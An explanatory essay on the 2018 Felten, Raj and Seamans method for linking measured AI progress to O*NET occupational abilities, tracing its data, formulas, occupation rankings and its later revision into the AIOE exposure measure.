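# The 2018 paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans linking advances in AI to occupations

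## The question the paper asked and the data it used

In May 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten and the management researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, a four-page article in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, the American Economic Association's journal of short conference papers. They wanted to find out which occupations recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) affects most. They combined a public record of how quickly AI systems improved at particular tasks, such as recognising images or translating text, with O*NET, a public US Department of Labor database of what each occupation requires of workers. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities closely related to the tasks at which AI has been improving.

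The article is short and partly out of date. Its AI data end in 2017, and Felten, Raj and Seamans have since changed the formula. Researchers still cite it largely because later measures build on it. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, counted 118 citations as of April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, uses the Felten, Raj and Seamans measure as one of three to identify work that current AI could do. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), also by Felten, Raj and Seamans, introduced the AI Occupational Exposure measure (AIOE) and describes it as a modified version of the 2018 method.

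Felten was at Princeton, and the listing for the trio's 2019 follow-up, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, places him in both computer science and public affairs. Raj and Seamans were at New York University's Stern School of Business. The first version of the 2018 paper is a conference draft dated 21 December 2017, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*. It covers more than the article's title and abstract do. It scores industries as well as occupations, and it simulates how a jump in one kind of AI (image recognition, speech recognition or real-time video games) would change the rankings.

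The published article's title drops the word "industries" from the draft's title and changes "skills" to "abilities". The second change is a correction, because O*NET lists skills and abilities separately and the 52 items used in the paper come from the abilities list. In the published abstract, Felten, Raj and Seamans estimate which occupational descriptions changed most because of AI between 2010 and 2015, and check the result against an update that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had scheduled in 2016. In the draft, the period runs to 2016 and the new definitions arrive in 2018. The draft's detailed rankings and correlations therefore may not match the published figures.

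### The debate in 2017

Most of the argument about AI and jobs at that time centred on Frey and Osborne's estimate, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They used the term to mean automation by computer-controlled equipment.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on their O*NET descriptions. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought existing equipment could do every task in the job. They then chose nine O*NET variables for things they expected to be hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Using the 70 labelled occupations, they trained a statistical classifier to predict the label from the nine variables, and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations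 in their data. They counted jobs with a probability above 0.7 as high risk.

Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. It scored about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That is a good result, but it only measures how well the classifier recovers the labels people had given it. Nobody in 2013 could have had evidence that those labels were right. Frey and Osborne were also more careful than many who quoted them. They put the time horizon at "perhaps a decade or two" and said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated.

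In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9 percent of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated whole occupations as being automated, when machines take over particular tasks. Two people with the same job title can do quite different tasks, and even in "high-risk" occupations many workers do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. They therefore estimated automatability for each worker, using an international survey of adults that records what individual workers do.

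Arntz and colleagues kept Frey and Osborne's judgements about which work is automatable but applied them at a different level, so the gap between 47 and 9 percent mostly doesn't reflect a disagreement about what computers can do. Both estimates rely on the same labelling exercise, and an error there would affect both.

### Recorded progress in place of forecasts

Felten, Raj and Seamans explained in the draft that they would measure AI by what the research literature had already recorded, whereas Frey and Osborne had relied on experts' views of what was possible. Felten and colleagues also left out robotics, which both earlier studies had included, and looked only at AI. Their result concerns AI's improvement over a past period, which in principle anyone can check.

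The draft describes earlier work by Mann and Püttmann (2017), who searched US patents granted from 1976 to 2014 for automation inventions and compared local employment with the number of such patents in use. Those patents cover automation in general, whereas Felten and colleagues wanted to distinguish between kinds of AI. They reasoned that "AI" is a loose name for several technologies that improve at different speeds and may affect work in different ways.

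Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) took the alternative approach in another article in the same May 2018 issue, *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* They applied a scoring rubric to 18,156 tasks in O*NET to judge how suitable each was for machine learning. They found that most occupations contain some suitable tasks and that few could be automated completely. Such a rubric gives finer detail about jobs than a list of 52 abilities, but it again relies on someone's opinion of what the technology could do.

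The 2018 method also relies on opinion. Someone has to decide whether progress in, say, speech recognition bears on the ability to understand spoken language, and how strongly. In the draft, computer science doctoral students and Felten, Raj and Seamans themselves made those decisions, and the three researchers called the outcome "rudimentary". The judges had to decide whether a kind of AI relates to a particular ability, rather than whether a machine can do a whole job. That narrower question is probably easier to answer sensibly, though judges can still get it wrong.

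### Exposure, substitution and complementarity

The paper's other departure was to take no position on whether AI replaces workers. Economists say a technology substitutes for labour when employers use it in place of people, and complements labour when it makes people's work more productive or valuable. Machine translation could do either. An agency might stop hiring translators, or keep them and have each one revise three times as many pages. In both cases, the translator's work is close to something AI does.

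Felten and colleagues later named this closeness exposure, meaning how strongly the abilities an occupation requires relate to what AI can do. They state in their 2021 article that the measure does not attempt to distinguish substitution from complementarity. They gave the same warning in the 2017 draft, although there they described the occupation scores with the words "impact" and "effect", which sound more definite than they intended. They also called the value of a score arbitrary. The scores are useful for comparing occupations, but they are not percentages of jobs and so cannot be compared with the 47 percent or the 9 percent.

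Earlier evidence gave Felten, Raj and Seamans some reason for holding back. The draft cites Graetz and Michaels (2015), who found no effect of industrial robots on labour, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), who found that robots led to job losses. Felten, Raj and Seamans still answered "no" to the question of whether AI will take all the jobs, because past automation had, on their reading, complemented more jobs than it replaced. Their scores neither support nor undermine this argument from history.

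The scores don't distinguish between good and bad effects on workers, so a high score is compatible with layoffs, higher pay, or no visible change. An official deciding where to spend money on retraining would need to know which of these is happening, and would have to combine the scores with data on employment and wages to find out.

### O*NET and its two ratings

O*NET has described American occupations since the 1990s, when it replaced the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. It covers knowledge, skills, tasks and working conditions as well as abilities. The 52 abilities are general human capacities such as oral comprehension, deductive reasoning, arm-hand steadiness, stamina and night vision.

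O*NET rates each ability in each occupation on two scales. Importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"), and level, the degree of the ability that the job demands, runs from 0 to 7. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which O*NET lists separately as a skill. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they may have to argue before a judge. When O*NET converts the level ratings to a scale of 0 to 100, lawyers score 70 and paralegals 54.

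Felten and colleagues call the level rating "prevalence". This name can mislead, because the rating measures how much of an ability the work demands, not how often a worker uses it. Their 2021 article gives the scale as 1 to 7, although its example contains zeros.

The example is the chief executive, an occupation with fairly high O*NET ratings for listening and speaking. Oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, and oral expression has an importance of 4.38 and a level of 5. Static strength and speed of limb movement are at the bottom of both scales, with an importance of 1 and a level of 0.

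The decimals come from averaging. In O*NET's *Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, a later round of the same exercise, eight analysts rate every ability and O*NET takes the mean, so seven ratings of 5 and one of 4 give 4.88. Oral comprehension for chief executives has an importance of 4.63 in that round, and a one-point change by one analyst would account for the difference from 4.5. All eight gave the lowest possible importance to nine of the 52 abilities, so the analysts hardly disagree at the extremes.

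The Department of Labor did not design O*NET to measure automation, as Frey and Osborne noted when they used it. O*NET also gives only one profile per occupation, so the objection that Arntz and colleagues raised, that people in the same occupation do different work, applies to the 2018 scores too. The objection is less serious for those scores because the claim that an occupation is exposed on average is much weaker than the claim that a machine could do all of it.

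### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's record of AI progress

The data on AI progress came from the AI Progress Measurement project, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) launched in June 2017. EFF is a US non-profit founded in 1990 that works on digital rights and privacy. In the launch announcement, it complained that there was no good single place to look up the state of the art in machine learning. It said it was interested mainly in policy and wanted to know which types of AI would soon need legal and political attention.

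*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a public online notebook of text, code and charts, created with support from the Open Philanthropy Project. Its data came from blog posts, review articles and websites that already tracked particular fields, and from research papers where those sources ran out. The notebook organizes the data into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is a category of task, such as identifying the objects in a picture. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a test dataset. The best known for pictures is ImageNet, the basis of a closely watched contest from 2010 to 2017. A measurement is one system's score on a metric at a particular time. Felten and colleagues took their AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, from this scheme and calculated a rate of improvement for each from the dated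 scores.

Anyone could add results, and Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to favour those at or near the best performance at the time. They admitted that they had not carefully checked which revision of a paper first reported a score for roughly the first hundred measurements, so some dates may be wrong. Such errors probably matter little over five years or more.

The gaps in the notebook matter more. It has plenty of results for Atari games and image datasets, and it charts scores for speech recognition, translation, reading comprehension and computer chess, but some other areas have few scores or none. Under pedestrian detection, it has links to five datasets and a note reminding the editors to import the scores. In the 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues set progress to zero wherever EFF had little or no information, including for pedestrian detection. That zero plainly means that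 no one had entered the scores, at a time when, according to the notebook, self-driving cars had drawn a lot of research to the problem.

The project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since, according to a notice at the top of the notebook; the 2021 article mentions only "less activity". This did not affect the 2018 paper, which covers 2010 to 2015. But the notebook describes the field as it stood in 2017, when Eckersley and Nasser called writing computer programs from plain-language specifications "a very unsolved problem". Anyone who wanted to run the 2018 calculation on newer AI would first have to update the record. For the AIOE, Felten, Raj and Seamans did not use rates of progress and gave every application the same weight.

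## How the 2018 scores were built and which occupations ranked highest

Felten and colleagues turned EFF's benchmark results into a rate of progress for each AI application, used a matrix to relate that progress to the 52 O*NET abilities, and then added up the results for the abilities each occupation needs. The slopes, rankings and simulation results come from their December 2017 draft, so the published figures may differ slightly.

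### From benchmark results to progress slopes

Benchmarks use different scales, even within one application. EFF had eight metrics for image recognition. Some measure how often a system names the wrong object in a photograph, while another measures how well it identifies which pixels belong to which object. Felten and colleagues rescaled each metric, calculated progress on it with a logarithmic function of the error rate, and then combined the results into a single number for the application, called its progress slope.

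On a logarithmic scale, a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 percent counts as much as a fall from 4 to 2 percent, because both halve it. This suits benchmarks, where the last few errors tend to be the hardest to remove. The draft does not include the exact function or the weights used to combine metrics, but the slope seems most likely to be the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the error rate. If so, image recognition's slope of 0.2300 means that errors fell by about a fifth each year and halved every three years, while translation's slope of 0.0091 means they fell by just under 1 percent a year.

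| AI application | Progress slope (2017 draft) |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.2710 |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.1890 |
| Visual question answering (answering questions about a picture) | 0.1490 |
| Generating images | 0.0925 |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.0180 |
| Language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text) | 0.0127 |
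| Translation | 0.0091 |
| Seven other applications | 0.0000 |

The four steepest slopes make up about 80 percent of the total, so the final scores depend heavily on video games, images and reading. The differences between applications are partly real, but some of the variation probably comes from the benchmarks, because a logarithm of the error rate suits certain tests much better than others.

Language modelling is a good example. Eckersley and Nasser cite estimates that people can predict English text to within about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, a measure of how uncertain the next character remains. Writers are not fully predictable, so no system can bring that figure down to zero, and a language model's score can't keep halving the way an image classifier's error rate can. Translation has a similar problem. The notebook records BLEU scores, an automatic measure of how closely a system's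 output matches a professional's translation, so a correct translation in different words can lose points. By contrast, one of the reading comprehension tests, a set of simple reasoning questions called bAbI, was easy enough that systems had already solved it when given 10,000 training examples for each type of question.

The slopes also measure how fast AI was improving, not how good it was. Strategy games have a slope of only 0.0180, even though Eckersley and Nasser described abstract games such as chess and Go as largely solved, with machines already playing better than people. The slope for video games is fifteen times as high, based on results from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

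Recent improvement is a reasonable measure for studying which jobs changed between 2010 and 2015. But an employer has reason to adopt a system when it is good enough to use, not just because it is improving quickly, and a technology may become good enough during a slow year or long after its fastest progress. The AIOE does not use the slopes, but some researchers still follow the original idea. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, built a new exposure measure that again connects benchmark progress to 52 human abilities and then to occupations.

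### Missing data counted as zero

Seven of the 16 applications have a slope of zero:

- video recognition
- conversation
- solving constrained, well-specified technical problems
- solving real-world technical problems
- generating computer programs from specifications
- automated hacking
- pedestrian detection for self-driving vehicles

The other six zeros, like the one for pedestrian detection, reflect gaps in EFF's records. For conversation, Eckersley and Nasser had results from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, but the organisers changed the questions every year, so scores were hard to compare from year to year. For program writing, they found one good dataset, which pairs the text of cards from two fantasy card games with the code that implements each card. For automated hacking, they described a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but gave no scores.

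Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, adapted the measure for 23 OECD countries and described these zeros differently. They write in a footnote that AI "has not made any progress" on seven of the 16 applications over the period, whereas the draft attributes the zeros to a lack of records.

Because the slope for conversation was zero, and the scores multiply slopes by raters' links between applications and abilities, conversation added nothing to any occupation's score, however strongly a rater linked it to the ability to express ideas in speech. The scores serve only to compare occupations, so leaving out an application lowers the relative position of jobs related to it and raises that of other jobs.

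Felten, Raj and Seamans could instead have given the seven applications the average of the nine known slopes, about 0.117. Conversation would then have counted for more than speech recognition and about nine times as much as language modelling. The average would also have been a guess. It would probably have been a worse guess than zero for program writing, which systems of the time could barely do, and a better one for pedestrian detection.

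### The matrix and the sum

To connect AI applications with human abilities, Felten, Raj and Seamans built a matrix with a row for each of 16 applications and a column for each of 52 abilities. They filled in its 832 cells with help from doctoral students, and planned to survey academic experts later for a finer version.

The draft describes the rest of the calculation in words. As a formula, it is:

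score_k = Σ_j (Σ_i s_i x_ij) L_jk I_jk

Most of the notation follows the authors' later papers, including *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023). The index i is an AI application, j an ability and k an occupation. The progress slope of application i is s_i, and the matrix entry x_ij is how closely that application relates to ability j. L_jk is O*NET's level rating, which Felten, Raj and Seamans call prevalence, and I_jk is its importance rating.

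The inner sum, calculated first, gives the amount of AI progress related to one ability, such as near vision. It multiplies each application's slope by its matrix entry for that ability and adds the 16 products. The result is the same for every occupation. The outer sum then multiplies the progress for each of the 52 abilities by a particular occupation's two O*NET ratings for that ability and adds the results.

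Because the formula multiplies the ratings together, an ability gets a large weight only when it is both important and needed at a high level. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance rating of 4.5 and a level rating of 4.88. Converted to scales from 0 to 1, these become 0.875 and 0.697, and their product is 0.61. Static strength is at the bottom of both scales, so its product is 0.

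The matrix is the hardest part of the method to assess because the draft omits the matrix, the number of students, and how often they agreed. Doctoral students in computer science would know what an image recognition system can do, but they have no special knowledge of how a dentist uses finger dexterity. If the group was small, one person's odd reading of an ability could affect hundreds of occupations. However, errors in 364 of the 832 pairs did not affect the historical scores, because seven of the slopes were zero.

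### A worked example with invented occupations

Suppose there are only two applications and two abilities. Image recognition relates only to near vision, and language modelling relates only to written comprehension, both with a matrix entry of 1. The slopes, 0.2300 and 0.0127 respectively, are real, but everything else in this example is invented.

An inspector who checks parts for defects has a combined weight (level times importance) of 0.56 for near vision and 0.09 for written comprehension. An editor has 0.20 for near vision and 0.72 for written comprehension. Their scores are:

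- Inspector: (0.2300 × 0.56) + (0.0127 × 0.09) = 0.130
- Editor: (0.2300 × 0.20) + (0.0127 × 0.72) = 0.055

The inspector scores more than twice as high as the editor, although the editor relies on reading more than the inspector relies on sight. If both slopes were 1, the editor would score 0.92 and the inspector 0.65. With the real slopes, even the maximum weight of 1 for written comprehension would raise the editor's score only from 0.055 to 0.059, still below the inspector's. Most of the editor's 0.055 comes from near vision.

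The matrix can have just as large an effect. Suppose the raters had connected written comprehension with the reading comprehension application, whose slope is 0.1890, instead of with language modelling. The editor would then score 0.182 and the inspector 0.146. Real raters may well have connected it with both. Both applications concern written text, but the slope for reading comprehension is about fifteen times the slope for language modelling, so a rater's choice between two similar labels could reverse the order of two occupations.

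### The first rankings

The draft lists the ten occupations at each end of the ranking.

| Rank | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airline pilots and flight engineers | Models |
| 2 | Physicists | Telemarketers |
| 3 | Surgeons | Changing-room and cloakroom attendants |
| 4 | Commercial pilots | Graders and sorters of agricultural products |
| 5 | Air traffic controllers | Shampooers |
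| 6 | General dentists | Housekeepers and maids |
| 7 | Biochemists and biophysicists | Vehicle and equipment cleaners |
| 8 | Mouth and jaw surgeons | Slaughterhouse workers and meat packers |
| 9 | Direct supervisors of firefighters and fire-prevention staff | Helpers in dining rooms, cafeterias and bars |
| 10 | Microbiologists | Food servers outside restaurants |

Most of the occupations on the left require long training, and most on the right require little. This differs from the usual account of earlier automation. As Georgieff and Hyee summarise it, computers and industrial robots mainly replaced routine work in low- and middle-skill occupations, while AI was making most progress on non-routine mental work, which medium- and high-skill workers often do. The 2018 ranking fits that description but is not strong evidence for it. Pilots and surgeons score high partly because O*NET rates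 many abilities as important to their work and needed at high levels, which would raise their scores under almost any set of slopes.

Telemarketers are the most surprising entry, because they talk and listen all day and a machine that could hold a conversation would be relevant to their job. But in the 2017 data, the slope is zero for conversation and close to zero for language modelling, and the slope for speech recognition is less than a third of the slope for video games. Telemarketing also requires little sight, movement or coordination, so the applications with steep slopes add little to its score. In 2023, Felten and colleagues used the later formula with all the weight on language modelling, and telemarketers ranked first.

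### Advancing one application at a time

Felten and colleagues also simulated advances in image recognition, speech recognition and real-time video games, one at a time, while holding the other applications constant. An advance in application i raises an occupation's score by the size of the advance multiplied by Σ_j x_ij L_jk I_jk. A bigger advance multiplies every occupation's increase by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. The simulated rankings therefore depend only on the matrix and the O*NET ratings, not on the doubtful slopes.

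Airline pilots rank first for image recognition, followed by commercial pilots, physicists, air traffic controllers and ships' captains. Architects and forensic science technicians are also in the top ten. Physicists rank first for speech recognition and air traffic controllers second, and this list adds psychologists, speech-language pathologists and anaesthesiologists. Airline pilots rank first for video games and surgeons second. The games list also adds firefighters and installers of mobile homes, which suggests that the raters connected games with physical abilities such as quick reactions and coordination. The effect of games also varied more across occupations than the effects of the other two.

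The lowest-ranked occupations also differ by kind of AI. Telemarketers rank last for both images and video games but are not in the bottom ten for speech. Proofreaders, telephone operators and court clerks are in the bottom ten only for video games. These results are plausible, which gives some reason to think that the matrix captures real differences between kinds of AI.

To score industries, Felten and colleagues weighted each occupation's score by how common the occupation is in the industry, using Bureau of Labor Statistics employment data, and added up the results. Transport industries ranked high in all three simulations. They took seven of the top ten places for image recognition, led by inland water transport, and six for video games, led by nonscheduled air transport. Metal ore mining, coal mining and logging were also in the top ten for video games. Transport took only three places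 for speech recognition, where scientific research and development services came first and securities exchanges and central banks were also in the top ten. Restaurants, caterers and boarding houses ranked near the bottom in all three simulations.

Felten, Raj and Seamans found that, apart from transport, the most affected occupations and industries "change quite dramatically" from one simulation to another. That seems too strong for occupations, because the three top-ten lists contain only 19 different occupations out of the hundreds in O*NET. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers and surgeons are on all three. The image recognition list shares five of its ten occupations with speech recognition and six with video games.

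### Why broad jobs score high

The most likely reason for this overlap is the outer sum, which adds up contributions across abilities. Each ability an occupation needs can raise its score and none can lower it, so a job that requires many abilities at high levels will tend to score well whichever application advances. A pilot, for example, needs good sight and hearing, quick reactions, steady control, spatial orientation and sound reasoning, and progress in almost any kind of AI relates to some of these.

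Graders and sorters of agricultural products are the opposite case. They examine produce and separate it by quality, which is close to what an image classifier does. Georgieff and Hyee use harvested fruit as an example of something robots can now identify and sort because AI has improved their vision. Yet in the simulation of better image recognition, this occupation is the fourth least affected, while physicists are the third most affected. Sorting produce probably requires only a few visual abilities at modest levels, so the sum over its abilities is low. A low score therefore doesn't show that AI is irrelevant to a job, since AI may be able to do the job's main task.

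Felten and colleagues wrote that the method "is not precise" and presented it as a way to begin a preliminary investigation. They warned that its accuracy depends on combining the benchmarks properly, on the validity of O*NET's job descriptions and on the weights in the matrix. The draft does not list breadth as a weakness, but the AIOE corrects for it by dividing each occupation's total by the sum of its ability weights.

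## How a survey of online workers turned the method into the AIOE measure

Felten, Raj and Seamans replaced the matrix first. In the 2017 draft they had planned to ask academic experts how each AI application relates to each ability. For their next version, the AI Occupational Impact (AIOI), which they posted in May 2019, they instead surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They kept the progress scores for 2010 to 2015, so the AIOI still measured how far AI had recently advanced on the abilities a job needs.

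### The survey and its critics

About 200 workers per application said whether the application could be used for a given ability, such as image recognition for peripheral vision. Georgieff and Hyee explain that the matrix entry is the share who said yes, so 120 out of 200 would give an entry of 0.6.

With 200 answers, one person's odd reading of an ability matters less than it did with a few doctoral students, and chance alone would rarely move a share by more than about seven percentage points. But the share measures how many people see a link, not how strong the link is. An ability would get an entry of 1 if all 200 people thought image recognition helped with it slightly, but only 0.5 if half thought image recognition could take it over completely and half saw no connection.

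The question is also vague. An O*NET ability is a lasting capacity of a person, so "used for peripheral vision" could mean helping someone who has peripheral vision or making peripheral vision unnecessary. This vagueness suits a measure that isn't meant to show whether AI replaces workers, but two people who both answered yes may have meant different things.

Georgieff and Hyee object that nobody knows the respondents' backgrounds, so they may not be AI experts. In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of research on AI and work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues are more concerned that general perceptions may oversimplify what jobs require. They also suspect that experts at EFF were too optimistic about AI's progress, but that has little bearing on the 2021 measure, which uses EFF's list of applications but not its rates of progress.

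In their 2021 article, Felten and colleagues answered the first objection by rebuilding the matrix with only respondents who had graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering. The matrix stayed consistent, so less educated respondents were probably not distorting the results. This is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because people don't learn what a financial examiner does from an engineering degree, and many engineers know little about speech recognition.

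The respondents could also all share the same mistake. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that averaging many opinions removes individual errors but not a bias that the whole crowd shares. If most people think of AI as a machine that thinks, engineers and non-engineers alike will link it to reasoning rather than to movement, and their matrices will be similar. The survey of AI researchers promised in the draft would have been a better test.

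### The AIOE formula

Felten and colleagues designed the AIOE, published in 2021, to identify the occupations AI is likely to affect, whereas the 2018 scores estimated where it had already had an effect. They chose ten applications for which EFF had recorded activity and progress since 2010. These were the nine with slopes above zero in the 2017 draft, plus the recognition of instrumental music. Conversation and pedestrian detection still do not contribute to the scores, this time because they are not among the ten.

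The calculation has two steps:

A_j = Σ_i x_ij

AIOE_k = (Σ_j A_j L_jk I_jk) / (Σ_j L_jk I_jk)

The exposure of ability j, written A_j, is the sum of its ten matrix entries. If half the respondents linked each application to an ability, that ability's exposure would be 5. The second step takes a weighted average of the 52 exposures, using the same kind of ability weights as in 2018.

| Term | 2018 impact score (2017 draft) | AIOE |
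|---|---|---|
| Applications | 16, seven of them with a slope of zero | 10 |
| Weight of each application | Its progress slope, s_i | 1 |
| Matrix entry, x_ij | Judgement of doctoral students and the authors | Share of survey respondents who saw a link |
| Weight of each ability | Level × importance, L_jk I_jk | The same, from O*NET's May 2020 release |
| Divisor | None | Sum of the occupation's ability weights |

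Before multiplying the two O*NET ratings, Felten and colleagues divide each by its maximum, 7 for level and 5 for importance, so that both count equally. This doesn't change the AIOE, because the same factor of 35 is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. They also report that using just one of the ratings gives much the same scores, since abilities that are very important in a job are usually needed at a high level too.

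Felten and colleagues gave the applications equal weights for simplicity and to avoid arbitrary decisions. This choice still gives some abilities more weight than others. Image recognition and answering questions about images overlap, so whatever they have in common counts twice, and four of the ten applications deal with language. The formula also treats each application as independent, so it only adds the entries for speech recognition and language modelling, even though a telephone system that combines them might do far more than either could alone. Felten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that modelling all the possible combinations would be infeasible.

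Finally, they averaged the results for closely related occupations, which reduced their number from 832 to 774, and rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. About half the scores are therefore negative, which means only that those occupations are less exposed to AI than average.

### Surgeons, physicists and the effect of dividing

Felten and colleagues explain the division by comparing surgeons with physicists. If they only add up exposure across abilities, as in 2018, surgeons rank third of 774 occupations, 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, and physicists rank fourth, at 3.14. After the division, physicists rank 61st, 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and surgeons rank 387th, 0.05 below it.

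An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose inductive reasoning has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity has 2. A physicist has a weight of 0.8 for reasoning and 0.1 for dexterity, while a surgeon has weights of 0.7 and 0.8.

- Physicist: the total is (6 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.1) = 5.0, and dividing by 0.9 gives 5.6.
- Surgeon: the total is (6 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.8) = 5.8, and dividing by 1.5 gives 3.9.

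The surgeon has the higher total because dexterity adds 1.6 to it. But dexterity has low exposure, so it lowers the surgeon's average. An extra ability lowers an occupation's score if it is less exposed than the occupation's average, which was not the case with the 2018 formula.

The surgeon in the example needs almost as much reasoning as the physicist, and having steady hands would not make an AI system that helps with diagnosis any less useful to a surgeon. The average does not reflect this, but it is still a better basis for comparing occupations than the total, because the number of abilities that O*NET rates highly is a poor measure of how much work a job involves.

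### The new rankings

| Rank | Highest AIOE | Lowest AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counsellors | Dancers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | Fitness trainers and aerobics instructors |
| 3 | Actuaries | Helpers of painters and plasterers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents outside retail, wholesale and farming | Workers who fix steel reinforcement in concrete |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Pressers of textiles and garments |
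| 6 | Judges and magistrates | Helpers of bricklayers, stonemasons and tilers |
| 7 | Procurement clerks | Helpers in dining rooms, cafeterias and bars |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Fence erectors |
| 9 | Mathematicians | Helpers of roofers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | Slaughterhouse workers and meat packers |

None of the draft's ten most affected occupations is in the AIOE's top 20. The two bottom tens share only dining-room helpers and slaughterhouse workers. Felten and colleagues describe the AIOE's highest-scoring group as almost entirely white-collar jobs that require advanced degrees. The jobs are white-collar, but procurement clerks probably don't need advanced degrees, and neither do the credit authorisers and clerks in 15th place.

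Office jobs score highest on the AIOE because the survey respondents linked all the applications most closely to cognitive abilities, such as deductive reasoning and written comprehension, and to sensory ones. They saw much weaker links to physical abilities like strength and to psychomotor ones, which involve controlling movement. The AIOE also lacks two features that raised the scores of physical jobs in the 2017 draft, the steep slope for video games and a total that grew with every ability a job needed.

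Surgeons and slaughterhouse workers both need steady hands and dexterity, but surgeons also need to spot problems and reason about them. Surgeons are in the middle of the AIOE ranking, while slaughterhouse workers are tenth from the bottom.

A second comparison, between accountants and mathematical technicians, shows how sensitive the ranks are. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the total ability weight for both, against 56.8 percent for the median occupation, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and technicians at the 68th. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining 20 percent, which is 90.6 percent sensory for accountants and 52.6 percent sensory for technicians. Physical and psychomotor abilities therefore make up about 2 percent of an accountant's total and 9 or 10 percent of a technician's. If the explanation is right, shifting less than 8 percent of a job's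 ability weight can move it 31 percentiles, so small differences in rank shouldn't be taken seriously.

The industry ranking, which averages the AIOE over each industry's workforce, changed just as much. Securities, accounting, insurance and legal services are now near the top. Logging, which was in the draft's top ten for video games, is 11th from the bottom, and truck transport is 16th from the bottom. None of the ten applications involves driving, so truck transport's low rank is not evidence that truck drivers are safe from self-driving vehicles.

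Felten and colleagues regard the emphasis on cognitive work as support for the method because it matches what scientists think about AI. In a short summary for general readers, they also called the results "consistent with prior research and common sense". But the matrix was made from the public's impressions, collected in the survey, so the ranking would look sensible to the public whether or not those impressions were correct.

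### Counting only language modelling

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 Felten and colleagues adapted the AIOE to language models. They put a weight α_i on each application:

A_j = Σ_i α_i x_ij

The 2021 measure sets every α to 1. The 2023 version sets α to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine applications, so an ability's exposure is the share of respondents who linked it to language modelling. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

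Telemarketers come first. University teachers take 14 of the top 20 places, led by teachers of English, foreign languages and history.

The matrix did not change either. Respondents had answered the survey by early 2021 at the latest, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 scores therefore give all the weight to language modelling but rely on what people thought it was good for before most of them had used it. Other researchers have continued to use the same answers. *Follow the money* (2024), which proposes an exposure measure based on AI startups, recalculates the AIOE for comparison, using O*NET's 2024 ratings and the 2021 matrix.

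### Why telemarketers went from near the bottom to the top

In the 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues had ranked telemarketers second from last. It is tempting to read their rise to first place as a measure of how far chatbots advanced in between, but three parts of the calculation had changed:

- **The weights.** Language modelling had about 1 percent of the total weight in the draft and has all of it in the 2023 version.
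- **The raters.** Mechanical Turk workers replaced the doctoral students and the authors.
- **The scaling.** Telemarketing depends heavily on a few abilities, such as speaking and listening. That produces a low total but can produce a high average.

Most of the telemarketers' rise had probably happened by 2021. Across all occupations, the language-modelling scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the original AIOE, where 1 would be a perfect match. With both sets of scores on the same scale, an occupation's two scores typically differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Telemarketers were not in the AIOE's top 20, but they are very unlikely to have been far down the list, because they come first on the language-modelling measure.

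The AIOE contains no data on how fast AI was improving. If telemarketers already scored high on it, it was because Felten and colleagues had changed the raters, added the division and stopped using the slopes. Advances in AI after 2017 had little to do with their score. Anyone could check this, because the 2021 matrix is public. Putting the 2017 slopes into the AIOE formula and changing nothing else would show how much the choice of weights matters.

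### What the 0.979 correlation implies

Felten and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that weighting the applications differently would hardly change the scores. The correlation of 0.979 supports this, since it shows that removing nine of the ten applications leaves the scores almost unchanged. That is reassuring for the AIOE as a general measure, because nobody knows the right weights. But it is a drawback for a project that set out to distinguish between kinds of AI, and whose 2017 draft reported that the most affected occupations changed dramatically from one kind to another.

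Only judges, history teachers, arbitrators and psychologists are in the top 20 on both measures. But scores near the top are close together, with 60 occupations above the physicists' 1.35, so differences of 0.2 are enough to change their order.

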